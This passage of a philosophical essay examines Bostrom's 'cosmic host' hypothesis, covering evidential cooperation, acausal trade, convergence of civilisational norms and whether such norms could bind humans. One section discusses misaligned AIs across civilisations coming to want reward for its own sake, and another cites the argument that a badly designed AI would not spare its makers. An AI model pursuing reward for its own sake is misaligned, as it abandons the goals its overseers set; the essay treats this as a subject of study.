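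Ndb > Msc + c

Let N and M both be a billion, b be 3 and c be 1. If d and s are both 0.001, you gain 3 million and lose about 1 million. If s is 0.01 instead, you still gain 3 million but lose about 10 million, so cooperating is a mistake. When N and M are equal, cooperating is worthwhile only if d is more than about a third of s. A large world can therefore make up for correlations that are weak with everyone, but not for correlations that are much weaker with agents whose values differ from yours.

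This simplifies a condition in Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which weights the gains by how likely other agents are to have different values and the losses by how likely they are to share yours. If you were certain that everyone shared your values, there would be nothing to trade. Oesterheld doubts that people correlate only with those who share their values, since agents with almost any goal, cruel or kind, could use the same evidential decision theory.

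### Which bargain?

ECL also requires the agents to settle on the same compromise without talking. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend it on Alice's aims or on Bob's. Alice gains 1 for every unit anyone spends on her aims. Bob's returns diminish, so x units from either person give him √(2x). If they both spend everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2.

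They could both do better, because the first unit that Alice spends on Bob is worth much more to him than the last unit he spends on himself. Many splits would leave both of them better off. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. Each would spend about 1.85 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's, leaving Alice with about 11.3 and Bob with about 3.8. Treutlein thinks this solution might stand out enough for similar agents to choose it independently. Oesterheld's method instead puts everyone's values on a common scale and maximises a weighted sum. Treutlein is wary of it because some ways of setting the scale leave certain agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

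Treutlein also finds that the gains depend heavily on each side's estimate of the probability that agents of the other kind exist. If returns diminish as Bob's do, the gains fall roughly with the square of that probability, so halving the probability cuts the gains to about a quarter. If returns diminish faster, the gains fall more slowly. A subgroup may also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein proves that a stable compromise exists under certain assumptions, but the Nash solution is not always stable.

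His model contains a finite number of agents, which he acknowledges is a problem because a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. In an infinite universe, the total gains and losses from cooperating could both be infinite, and comparing them would require a measure. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its reading list, CLR's *Overview*, that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

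### Acausal trade and simple norms

ECL relies on agents being similar, but acausal trade could work between agents who are not alike, because it relies on them modelling each other. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each will cooperate only if the other does. If each tried to predict the other by running it, neither would finish, because the first would be running the second, which would be running the first, and so on. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues showed that some programs can avoid this loop by looking for a proof that the other will cooperate. A theorem of logic guarantees that two suitable programs will find such a proof.

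Treutlein thinks acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI, but he sees no sharp line between acausal trade and ECL. Unless two agents are identical, each has to work out what the other would do in a slightly different situation, while the other is trying to do the same. You then cannot settle your beliefs about the other agent before you choose, because what it does may depend on what you have committed to. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, gave this as one of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

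Trade also raises the possibility of threats, because a host that can reward distant agents for what it predicts they will do can also punish them. Treutlein shows that if parties can strengthen their position by choosing what happens when bargaining fails, the resulting bargain can leave someone worse off than no cooperation would. He doubts that coercion matters for ECL, where nobody makes explicit threats, but he doesn't rule it out.

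Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on the mathematics of cooperation between programs, argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that general norms would matter more than specific trades. Modelling one partner in detail takes a lot of computation, and there are too many possible partners to consider one by one. It takes less computation to identify principles that a very wide range of agents would accept, and then to follow them. Simple principles have an advantage because more agents will think of them. Critch's main example is respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. He expects the results to look more like ordinary decency than the strange bargains people often associate with acausal trade.

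If Critch is right, humans could take part without a detailed model of any host. They could guess, for example, that most agents dislike invasion. But the difficulty of modelling other agents favours simple norms only among agents who want to coordinate with almost everyone. Two superintelligences that knew each other well could make a detailed bargain that harms other agents. Simple norms also aren't necessarily kind, since "the strongest decides" is as simple as "respect boundaries".

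### Whether humans could take part

The members of a host are better placed for acausal coordination than humans are. Oesterheld notes that the decisions of two AIs explicitly built on the same decision theory may correlate more strongly than those of two humans. A superintelligence's choices might be good evidence about what other superintelligences choose but almost no evidence about what humans choose. It would then have good reason to cooperate with other superintelligences and much less reason to include humans.

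Humans may not reason this way. When Hofstadter tried a version of the 20-player game on friends and colleagues, 14 refused to cooperate. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran prisoner's dilemmas in which 97% of players refused after hearing that the other player had refused, and 84% refused after hearing that the other had cooperated. Only 63% refused when they did not know the other player's choice. We would expect this if people took their own choice as evidence about the other player's, but the usual explanation is that they were being irrational. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

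Oesterheld also argues that superrational agents can safely leave out anyone who does not reason superrationally. This would exclude animals, young children and convinced causal decision theorists. He cares about their welfare anyway, but a host whose only motive was ECL would have no reason to help them, and perhaps none to help most humans alive today.

A further problem is that a host able to predict humans accurately would already know how we behave, so its own kindness would be no evidence of ours. Oesterheld imagines a similar case in the 20-player game. A postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the players' answers tells you, before you post yours, that 18 of the other 19 will refuse. Your own choice then gives you almost no new evidence about them, so you may as well refuse too.

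Updateless decision theorists answer that an agent should follow whatever policy it would have committed to before it learned the facts. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you get $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. Similarly, an updateless host might cooperate with humans even though it already knew what they would do, but only if cooperating looked worthwhile before it knew.

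Nate Soares, another AI researcher, argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that weak parties should not rely on any of this. An agent that reasons well about such problems cooperates when it gains from doing so, and it gains only if the other side's cooperation depends on its own. Humans cannot inspect a superintelligence to tell whether it would honour a bargain, so they will behave the same way whether or not it would, and it gains nothing by honouring one. Soares was addressing the hope that a badly designed AI would spare its makers, but humans know even less about a distant host.

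One reply is that cooperation comes in degrees. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote a series of essays on ECL in 2023, holds that how much cooperation it recommends depends on how similar the agents are. In the simple two-person case, if d is only 0.01, a host should still help humans when their cooperation is worth more than 100 times what the host gives up by helping. A civilisation with a million galaxies might lose almost nothing by sparing one planet, and a young species that could one day run a galaxy may have a lot to offer. This reply makes Soares's conclusion less bleak if d is small but positive, but it fails if d is zero, as Soares's argument gives some reason to think.

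Oesterheld has a different reply, which doesn't require the weak to offer anything. He imagines a long line of similar people who do not know their own positions. Each can either take $2 or give $5 to the next person down the line. Nobody can repay the person above. But if you give, the person above you has probably given too, so you should expect to be $3 better off than if you take the $2. In the same way, a civilisation that might one day meet a stronger one has a reason to be kind to weaker ones. Paul Almond similarly suggests that a civilisation should treat the people it simulates well, because this makes it more likely that its own simulator, if it has one, is kind.

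This argument works only while the powerful are unsure of their position. If everyone in the line learns their place, the first person has nobody above them and takes the $2. The second person foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would have no such reason to be generous, unless it was updateless or had committed to generosity before it found out. The argument also assumes that stronger civilisations would have a general policy of helping the weak, but they might help only those who reason as they do.

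Some members of a host might care about the weak. Bostrom points out that such agents could spend their own resources protecting them, or use their influence over shared norms to make others do so. Soares's argument does not count against this possibility, which depends on what the powerful want and not on whether the weak have anything to trade.

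## Whether powerful civilisations would come to share norms

The members of a host could influence places far beyond their reach and still make conflicting demands, which would leave a young civilisation with no norm to follow.

A norm is a standard that several parties keep to, partly because each expects the others to keep to it and to react against anyone who doesn't. Bostrom similarly describes human norms as growing out of open or unspoken agreement within a group and including a duty to punish people who break them, if only by gossip or exclusion. Under domination, a rule holds only because one party can impose it with little effort. A civilisation with a million galaxies could forbid a single planet to launch probes, but the planet would obey only until the larger civilisation lost interest.

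Over time, people can come to accept a norm that a stronger power first imposed on them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of Mormon polygamy. The US government put heavy pressure on the Mormon Church to end the practice, the Church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

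Norms can also partly reflect domination. Bostrom accepts that powerful individuals and coalitions have more influence over a group's norms. The weak may still gain, for example when one faction of an elite offers them protection in return for support against another. But if one member of a host were far stronger than the rest, the host's norms might be little more than that member's wishes.

### From open conflict to a single will

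Bostrom describes a spectrum of possible hosts, from those whose members are in open conflict to those with a single will. In between are hosts whose members have unrelated aims and hosts whose members cooperate. Some hosts would be unified by definition, such as the greatest possible being of some theologies.

Shared norms belong in the middle of this spectrum, because civilisations that ignore each other have no common expectations and a solitary god has no peers to help uphold its commands. Bostrom suggests several ways a host with many members might move towards unity. The members might come to want the same things, or find a way to coordinate while wanting different things.

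### Whether reflection leads to the same values

Some philosophers have held that sufficiently enlightened people all arrive at the same preferences. Mathematicians on any planet would presumably agree that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and ethics might be like that. If so, something outside the thinkers must lead them to the same answer. They would also have to act on it.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom himself defended in 2012, is a well-known reason to doubt that powerful civilisations would come to share norms. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could want to fill its galaxy with paper clips without making any mistake of fact or logic, so further thought might not change its mind. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible. If evolution and engineering tend to produce a narrow range of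 goals, the minds that actually exist in a host could be much more alike than the thesis might suggest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even humans would converge. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets people pursue exactly what they want, differences in their purposes will matter more. A life designed for the most intense pleasure might end up as uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied preferences would see little value in it. Humanity has so far done very little moral reflection, and more of it could drive people's views further apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

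Their main argument depends on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, different minds might discover the same ones, but the truths could be so strange that few people would want to act on them. If believing a moral claim automatically motivated people to act on it, some would avoid finding out what morality required. If there are no such truths, minds with different starting points have little reason to arrive at the same norms. Even two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

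One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusions is more encouraging for Bostrom. They think that either almost no convergence or very broad convergence is more likely than the outcome many people expect, in which humans who reflect enough converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences are too vague to bring everyone to the same precise view. If humans did converge, the cause would probably be something that would also work on other minds, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences. On this view, a lasting agreement among humans who had reflected freely would be evidence about what the host believes.

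They also ask whether people would agree closely enough about value to create a nearly ideal future, which is more agreement than a host needs. Civilisations with very different plans for their own galaxies could still agree not to seize each other's, just as drivers with different destinations can agree to keep to the left.

### Societies with AI advisers

Bostrom also suggests that the development of societies may have attractors, which are states that many different starting points lead to. Societies with AI advisers and reliable ways of redesigning themselves might all drift towards the same values. He doesn't think the present variety among human societies is strong evidence against this, because their material and technological conditions will change profoundly.

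The suggestion works only if there are few stable ways to run an advanced society. Advanced societies may face some pressure to develop similar institutions, since any society that relies on AI advisers needs ways to check their honesty and correct their errors. But similar institutions can serve opposite aims, and two empires that audit their advisers in the same way could still go to war. Differences in values could also persist, because a society that could rewrite its members' desires might use that power to make its existing values permanent.

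Advisers may not question a society's aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to put that outlook into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. Some people might accept the results of long reflection only if the reflection could never lead them away from their religion.

The recent spread of liberal values doesn't show that there is an attractor either. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these values may have spread because they suit industrial and post-industrial economies. That advantage could disappear once human labour no longer has economic value. Much more authoritarian values might have spread if the other side had won the Second World War or the Cold War.

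### AIs that go wrong in the same way

Some members of a host might be AIs that do not share their makers' values. There is no limit to the goals such AIs could have, but Bostrom raises the possibility that almost all failures to align an AI, in every civilisation, lead to the same goal. He claims only that nobody understands the matter well enough to rule this out. For example, if most civilisations trained their AIs with rewards, many of those AIs might come to want reward for its own sake.

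Powerful civilisations would come to share norms only if they used similar methods and made similar mistakes. Their norms would not converge if an AI's final goal depended on accidents of its training, such as which examples its makers chose.

Even if the failures were all alike, the AIs might have nothing to agree on. In an appendix, Bostrom imagines a host whose members all want high reward. Each wants reward for itself, so a new superintelligence that wanted the same would do the others little good. Philosophers call such a preference indexical, because what it refers to depends on who has it. Sharing an indexical preference can cause conflict, as when two drivers both want the last parking space. AIs that all wanted the cosmos to contain as many paper clips as possible would be much better partners, because none would care who made the clips.

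The same problem affects evolved species. Natural selection usually favours organisms that look after themselves and their relatives, so if it pushes minds on different planets in a common direction, it may push them towards indexical values. If a million civilisations each put their own descendants first, they would have similar values but many reasons for conflict.

### Minds with a different history

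Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for aliens in 1960, thought the fossil record showed a steady increase in brainpower that would probably occur on other planets too. In *Paleontological Tests*, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver (2007) calls this the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which apes take over the role humans left vacant. He thinks the trend comes from choosing the species with the largest brain for its body and tracing its ancestry, just as choosing elephants would reveal a trend towards longer noses.

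Lineweaver argues that the larger brains of dolphins and birds are not independent evidence of a trend, even though they evolved after those animals' ancestors separated from ours. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago and already had a head, a small brain and genes that could alter that brain. He makes a similar point about eyes. The animals that evolved them separately had been apart for only about 500 million of the 4,000 million years that life has existed, or roughly 12%, so they shared the same biochemical tools. Aliens would share none of this history. Dolphins have also had large brains for about 20 million years without developing technology such as radio telescopes, so large brains alone have not been enough to produce it.

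Lineweaver's conclusion is about how often technological intelligence arises. It doesn't imply that aliens who develop technology would be unlike us. Any civilisation in a host must be able to plan, keep records and organise very large projects, however it evolved. But his argument about shared ancestry also applies to morality. People in every society value loyalty and fair exchange, but they all belong to one species and have the same basic emotions, so their agreement is weak evidence about what aliens value.

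In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills and his co-authors are less sure that human intelligence is so special. Crows and several other animals use tools, and humans may differ from them in degree more than in kind. This supports the case for intelligent aliens more than for shared values, because crows are distantly related to us. Lineweaver calls his own evidence indirect and supports the search for alien signals because he may be wrong.

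Civilisations with no common ancestry could still face the same problems. Insects, birds and bats all evolved wings because they lived in the same air. Any two civilisations that want the same star have to fight over it, share it or agree who gets it.

### Bargaining across light-years

Bostrom thinks that members of a host who meet could develop norms much as humans do. In his 2022 draft, he imagines two communities, each with the norm that everybody should favour only that community's members. They can ignore the conflict while they live apart. If they have to deal with each other often, he recommends that they work out revised norms, or at least some rules for how they treat each other. Such an agreement is likely only if neither side can easily conquer the other and each can detect and respond to a breach.

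Distance makes both detection and punishment slow. Suppose that two civilisations are L light-years apart, and that each gives up c a year to provide the other with b a year. If one stops paying, the other finds out L years later, and the loss of its help takes another L years to arrive. The cheat therefore enjoys b a year for 2L years and then gets nothing, while an honest civilisation gets b − c a year for as long as the arrangement lasts. If both discount the future at an annual rate r, honesty is better only when:

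r < ln(b/c) / 2L

With b at 3 and c at 1, civilisations that discount the future at 1% a year could sustain this arrangement only if they were less than about 55 light-years apart. To sustain it across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, they would need a discount rate below roughly 0.0005%. Advanced civilisations might be far more patient than humans, but the rate must also include the chance that the arrangement ends because a partner dies out or changes its mind. Even civilisations that did not mind waiting would have to expect the arrangement to last at least about 180,000 years on average.

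Norms that depend on punishment are likely to cover what neighbours can observe, because some breaches would never be detected. A treaty about who may occupy which stars would be fairly easy to check, since a civilisation can see a fleet crossing its border. A treaty against creating simulated people who suffer would be almost impossible to check from outside, since the simulations could run on a computer deep inside another civilisation's territory.

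Civilisations could partly avoid the problem by agreeing on rules before they spread out. A speaker in an 80,000 Hours interview said that humanity's descendants will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and that we might want to settle some things for all of them first. If every probe carried the same unalterable rules, a single civilisation could maintain common standards across millions of galaxies without further negotiation. But those standards would cover only its own settlers, who would negotiate poorly with settlers from elsewhere because they could not change their rules.

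Most civilisations in a very large universe will never meet, so they could share norms only by having similar values or by coordinating acausally, which works best between agents who reason alike.

### An arbiter for enemies

Enemies may also want the same outcome. Bostrom gives the example of two countries at war that both wish a strong enough arbitrator would make them stop. The members of a divided host might likewise all favour a norm of peace that none of them could establish alone.

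Two civilisations will settle only if both expect to lose more from war than from a settlement, which isn't true of every conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. If two civilisations each cared only about being ahead of the other, no settlement could satisfy both.

An arbiter also has to be strong enough to restrain both sides and trustworthy enough not to take over. Across large distances, it would need forces near each border that could act without waiting for instructions. The two sides might build those forces together, as machines whose designs both could inspect. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts. This would solve the problem of trust, but it could turn the norm into domination. Even though both sides chose the rule freely, it would no longer depend on what they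 expect of each other if they obeyed it only because an unstoppable machine enforced it.

### Civilisations with no wish to influence others

If most powerful civilisations took no interest in anyone else, they might never try to agree on anything. One reason to doubt this is that expansion seems to be easy. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that a civilisation that already spans the stars could launch a project to colonise every galaxy within reach using only modest resources, with an energy requirement of about six hours of the Sun's output. If every advanced civilisation refrained from colonising, not one across billions of galaxies and billions of years could have chosen otherwise, according to a remark quoted by SciTechDaily. Even where the majority opposed expansion, a splinter group could launch its own probes, and the majority might then expand to stop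 it from taking everything.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, reply that civilisations may be unable to keep growing exponentially. A population that grew by 1% a year would multiply by 10²², the number of stars in the observable universe, in just over 5,000 years. Light would cross only about a twentieth of the Milky Way in that time. Fast-growing civilisations would therefore have to slow down or collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum point to human groups that have lived without constant growth, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) also supports this point and rejects the view of human history as a series of colonial expansions, because most societies have not behaved that way.

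A civilisation that could not sustain exponential growth could still expand across the galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite estimates that this would take 1 to 100 million years. Even at a tenth of the slowest estimated pace, it would take a billion years, about a tenth of the galaxy's age. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) raises a different objection. Colonies would hardly depend on each other because so little can travel between stars, so the collapse of one would not bring down the rest. This independence makes a widespread collapse less likely, but it would also make it hard for colonies to keep a common set of norms.

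If Haqq-Misra and Baum are right, the civilisations that survive may all have learned to restrain their growth. This would be a kind of convergence, arising because the others had disappeared. Restraint would become a norm only if the survivors expected it of one another. They might have good reason to, because a fast-growing neighbour could ruin them before it collapsed.

Other civilisations might wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The background temperature of space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will eventually fall to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, so the same energy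 could then support about 10³⁰ times as much computing. But in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argue that civilisations gain nothing by waiting, because computers can already transfer their waste entropy to nearby matter that is not yet fully disordered.

If some civilisations aestivate, they will take no part in negotiations for billions of years, and may wake up with views that everyone else has abandoned. But they need their stores to be there when they wake, so they would have to leave guards behind and would have a strong interest in a norm against taking others' resources.

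In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, that advanced civilisations turn inwards, moving into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms until they live in something like a black hole. He also proposed that they stay silent on principle, because their messages would reduce the valuable variety among younger civilisations. If Smart is right, there is a universal norm, and it forbids the kind of influence that Bostrom describes. But his hypothesis requires every advanced civilisation to behave in the same way, so a single one that chose to expand would be a serious problem for it.

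A civilisation that expands will control more galaxies than one that stays at home, so it matters more to the host, and its preferences are more likely to dominate at the largest scale. But a civilisation that wants to expand may not want to influence others. It could fill a million galaxies to use their energy without ever thinking about the inhabitants of other galaxies.

### Which norms a diverse host could keep

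A norm is most likely to be shared across a diverse host if members can see when someone breaks it and each of them gains from it whatever their goals are. Respect for borders, Critch's main example of a principle that most agents would accept, does well on both counts. Civilisations that want to make art, make paper clips or sleep for a trillion years all need territory, and neighbours can see an invasion. Keeping agreements does fairly well too, at least when the agreements concern things that others can observe. A duty to create as much happiness as possible does badly, because many members may not care about happiness and nobody could check how much there was.

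Members can also trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people have ordinary moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, each group would get a future it considered close to ideal. Sometimes two groups could use the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create beings who were both blissful and wise.

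Trade could spread norms that most members of the cosmic host don't care about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could persuade an indifferent majority to treat them well, provided that doing so took few resources. A few compassionate civilisations might protect young species across the cosmos in the same way, if they had something to offer in return and could check that the others kept the agreement.

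Members of a cosmic host might find it harder to trade with each other if their values were more similar. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both value worship but have different gods, and a third who mainly cares about the environment. Either worshipper could probably make a better bargain with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no single act of worship can serve both gods. Similarly, civilisations that all want as much matter as possible, each for a slightly different purpose, have little to exchange. Bostrom's mechanisms for producing similar values could therefore leave a host more divided, unless those values became identical.

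Most members might welcome a norm against threats, such as a threat to mistreat a great many animals unless an animal lover hands over resources. But those with the least to fear from threats would have little reason to support it. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not convinced that a legal system could reliably prevent threats and also be stable and acceptable to everyone.

Even the norms most likely to last may do little for a species like ours. A norm of respecting borders protects civilisations that can defend them, and humans could not defend theirs against a civilisation that spans galaxies. Two such civilisations might divide the Milky Way between them and respect the boundary for a billion years without consulting humans.

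## Whether the norms of powerful agents would bind humans

If two civilisations divided the Milky Way without consulting us, humans might obey their rules out of fear. This prudential reason would disappear if the civilisations lost the power to punish. Bostrom thinks humans could also have moral reasons to respect cosmic norms, and suggests three possible grounds. One depends on an unusual account of what morality is, which he set out in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*.

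### Morality as slightly idealised praise and blame

Bostrom starts with how people who live together learn to predict which acts will make others angry. They build an internal model that warns them when they are about to commit such an act. The victim's friends may get angry too, so the model has to cover the reactions of a whole group. Over time, people often come to care about behaving well for its own sake.

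On this account, a group's moral norms are a slightly idealised version of how it praises and blames. Suppose villagers shun a mother for feeding her children a berry they wrongly believe is poisonous. They would stop if they learned the truth, so the village has a norm against poisoning children but not against feeding them that berry. Bostrom compares norms to grammar, which describes how people speak, leaving out slips of the tongue.

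The extrapolation distance is the amount of idealisation involved. It is short when we correct a mistake about a berry, and very long when we work out what the villagers would think if they were far more intelligent, knew every relevant fact and reflected for a million years. Bostrom keeps the distance short for human norms because the mother can't give her neighbours a million years to think, though she can show them that the berry is harmless.

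A whole community can still be wrong. If a slight correction would lead everyone to agree with a dissenter, the dissenter was already right. If it would split the community into two equal camps, there may be no fact about who is right.

Because communities belong to larger ones, Bostrom conjectures that their norms form a hierarchy, which may run from families and countries up to the cosmic host. He calls the norms above the human level "higher morality". A dissenter could be right by the standards of higher morality even if her own community would still condemn her after correcting its obvious mistakes.

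Bostrom thinks the extrapolation distance, the gap between idealised norms and actual practice, might be longer for the host's norms than for human norms in one sense and shorter in another. The host's norms might be much further than idealised human norms from how people actually praise and blame, because superintelligent beings could work out where very long reflection leads. But they might be very close to how the host already behaves, since it has probably had plenty of time to bring its conduct into line with its ideals. This assumes that the host's members all arrived at the same ideals and wanted to live by them.

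### One norm and four reasons to follow it

*Base Camp* leads to only one of Bostrom's three grounds. An example adapted from *What can we say about the cosmic host* can show how the three differ. Suppose the host has a norm against contaminating moons that have simple life, and humans want to settle such a moon.

- The prudential reason to stay away is that the host may be able to affect something humans care about.
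- On the **constitutive** ground, the host's norm is part of what makes contamination wrong.
- On the **derivative** ground, contamination may be harmless in itself, but humans ought to respect the host's wishes in the way that guests respect the rules of a house.
- On the **epistemic** ground, contamination is right or wrong whatever the host thinks, but the host probably knows more about it than humans do.

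If the host drops the norm, then on the constitutive ground, the derivative reason that helped make contamination wrong lapses, just as a reason to keep off a lawn lapses when the owner stops minding. On the epistemic ground, contamination is as wrong as before, but humans have new evidence about how wrong it is.

### Would cruelty be right if the host approved of it?

The constitutive ground resembles theological voluntarism, a family of views on which God's will helps to determine the moral status of acts, characters or states of affairs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theological Voluntarism*, 2002). *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* treats the host as whatever functions as God, so the best-known objection to theological voluntarism may also apply to the host.

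The objection comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Similarly, if the host condemns cruelty because cruelty is wrong, then cruelty was already wrong and the host's norms did not make it so. *Euthyphro Dilemma* points out that this answer contradicts the basic idea of theological voluntarism, and it contradicts the constitutive ground for the same reason. It does not contradict the epistemic ground, because the host might still be very good at recognising what is wrong.

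The alternative is that cruelty is wrong because the host condemns it. Cruelty would then have been acceptable if the host had approved of it, and calling the host good would mean little more than that it meets its own standards. One response is to accept this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* calls biting the bullet.

Many religious philosophers say that only a loving God's commands create obligations, and that a loving God would never command cruelty. *Can God's Goodness Save the Divine Command Theory* asks why it is good to be loving. If being loving is good in itself, at least one moral truth does not depend on God. If it is good only because God is loving, it seems that being hateful would have been just as good if God had been hateful.

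This response helps Bostrom even less, because nothing in his definition makes the host loving. He suggests that morality might depend on an idealised version of cosmic norms, but the result varies with how we idealise them. If we only corrected the host's factual errors, a cruel host that was already well informed would stay just as cruel. We could also remove the cruelty, but only by applying a standard that did not come from the host.

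Carson (2012), in *Divine will/divine command moral theories and the problem of arbitrariness*, argues that several such theories, including his own theory based on God's preferences, can escape the charge that they make God's will arbitrary. Bostrom could similarly argue that norms worked out by a million civilisations over a billion years would not be arbitrary, since each civilisation would have had reasons for agreeing to them. In 2022 he also suggested that morality may have a function, roughly to regulate social life so that it runs more smoothly. If so, a rule that everyone should torture strangers at random might not count as a moral norm. But a rule that let members of the host do as they liked with planets whose inhabitants were too weak to resist might serve that function, because it could keep the peace among the members.

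### Whether might makes right

Bostrom himself raises the concern that if the powerful have more influence over norms, and morality consists of a slightly idealised version of those norms, his view may come too close to the old saying that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must.

In the 2024 draft, Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might reflect the preferences of the host's members weighted by their resources or power. He lists several ways of giving civilisations a say, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of available energy. Under the energy rule, a single civilisation with 60% of the energy could outvote a million others. Bostrom thinks humans should not insist on the rule that seems fairest to them if the cosmic order follows a different one. That is reasonable advice for a newcomer to a tolerable system, but it leaves the million outvoted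 civilisations with no standard for criticising the system they live under.

One of his replies is that altruism or rivalry among the strong can still produce norms that protect the weak. A norm that everyone's welfare counts equally might also develop from earlier norms without anyone planning it. He thinks humans could have some say in the cosmic norms. The host would presumably welcome evidence and arguments from anyone. But humans would need influence to change a norm merely because they preferred a different one. They might earn that influence with their own resources, receive it under a kind of cosmic welfare system, or get it as a gift from a generous civilisation.

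All of this may happen, but the objection is that if no such protection developed, then on the constitutive ground the strong could mistreat the weak without doing anything wrong by the standards of higher morality.

Bostrom's other reply suggests that our moral words may work like "water", which refers to H₂O even when we talk about an imaginary planet whose lakes contain some other liquid that its inhabitants call "water". Philosophers call such a word a rigid designator. The norms we actually have would fix what our moral words refer to. If a society had the norm "might makes right", its members might speak truly when they called it "permissible" to abuse the powerless, because they would mean something different by the word. In our sense of the word, the abuse would still be impermissible.

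Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, calls this move "rigidifying" and thinks it achieves very little, because the other society can fix the reference of its own words in the same way. The two societies would then mean different things by their words, and neither could accuse the other of a mistake. Bostrom seems to share some of this doubt, since he ends his discussion of the reply by asking what depends on it.

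If human norms fix what we mean by "wrong", the host's norms determine only what is wrong in the host's sense, and humans can ask why they should care about that. A cruel host could not then make cruelty right in our sense, but the constitutive ground would have to be given up. Bostrom could say that our moral words referred to the highest level of norms all along, whatever those norms turned out to be. But then cruelty would be right in our sense if the highest norms favored it.

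Bostrom's example of two communities, each with the norm that everybody should favour only its own members, also suggests when a host's norms might bind humans. If the communities are fairly separate, Bostrom thinks each could treat the other's "ought" as a different concept, which he writes as "ought*", and take little interest in it. If they are similar and interact a lot, he recommends treating the dispute as a real disagreement in which at most one side is right. Humans and a host in an unreachable galaxy are about as separate as two communities can be, so by this test the host's norms determine only what we ought* to do. The constitutive ground is much stronger for a civilisation that humans live alongside.

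Humans also may not belong to the community whose norms these are. On Bostrom's account, norms grow out of the way members of a group respond to one another, and humans have never exchanged praise or blame with a host. People have norms about how to treat chickens, but chickens aren't members of the community that made these norms, and nobody thinks the norms bind them. Humans might be in the same position as the chickens. *What can we say about the cosmic host* adds that if the arrangements between civilisations of very unequal power are really coercive, humans have less moral reason to comply with them and perhaps more prudential reason. It also questions how far a host could bind anyone if its influence were small compared with that of all technologically mature civilisations.

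### Windows, houses and borders

The derivative ground avoids these difficulties because it relies only on ordinary duties. Bostrom gives three examples in which he thinks you may have a moral reason to comply with other people's wishes or rules. In the first, you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who have all asked to keep the window open, and you are strong enough to shut it anyway. In the second, you visit a house whose owner has rules that seem odd and misguided. In the third, you move to a country with some mildly harmful laws that you had no part in making and could break without anyone noticing.

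Different ethical theories can support these reasons. A utilitarian can point to the other passengers' comfort, a Kantian to the respect you owe them, and a virtue ethicist to the arrogance of imposing your will because you can. But the cases have features that the relationship between humans and a host may lack.

The passengers made a request, whereas no host has asked humans for anything. This difference may not matter much, because a request is mainly evidence of what people want, and a good enough guess about the host's wishes might replace it. If the passengers were asleep but you knew that they felt ill without fresh air, you would still have a reason to leave the window open. Bostrom also specifies that all the passengers want the window open. If half of them wanted it shut, the duty to respect their wishes would not settle what you should do, and members of a host may be just as divided.

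A more serious difference is that the passengers breathe the air, whereas nothing we do to a moon in our solar system will ever affect the members of an unreachable civilisation, even if they have wishes about it. If a stranger on another continent wanted your bedroom window open, you would have hardly any reason to open it. Respect for the wishes of the dead may be a counterexample, because many people think they should carry out a will even though its author will never know. But wills usually deal with the author's own body and property, and a distant civilisation has no such claim to that moon.

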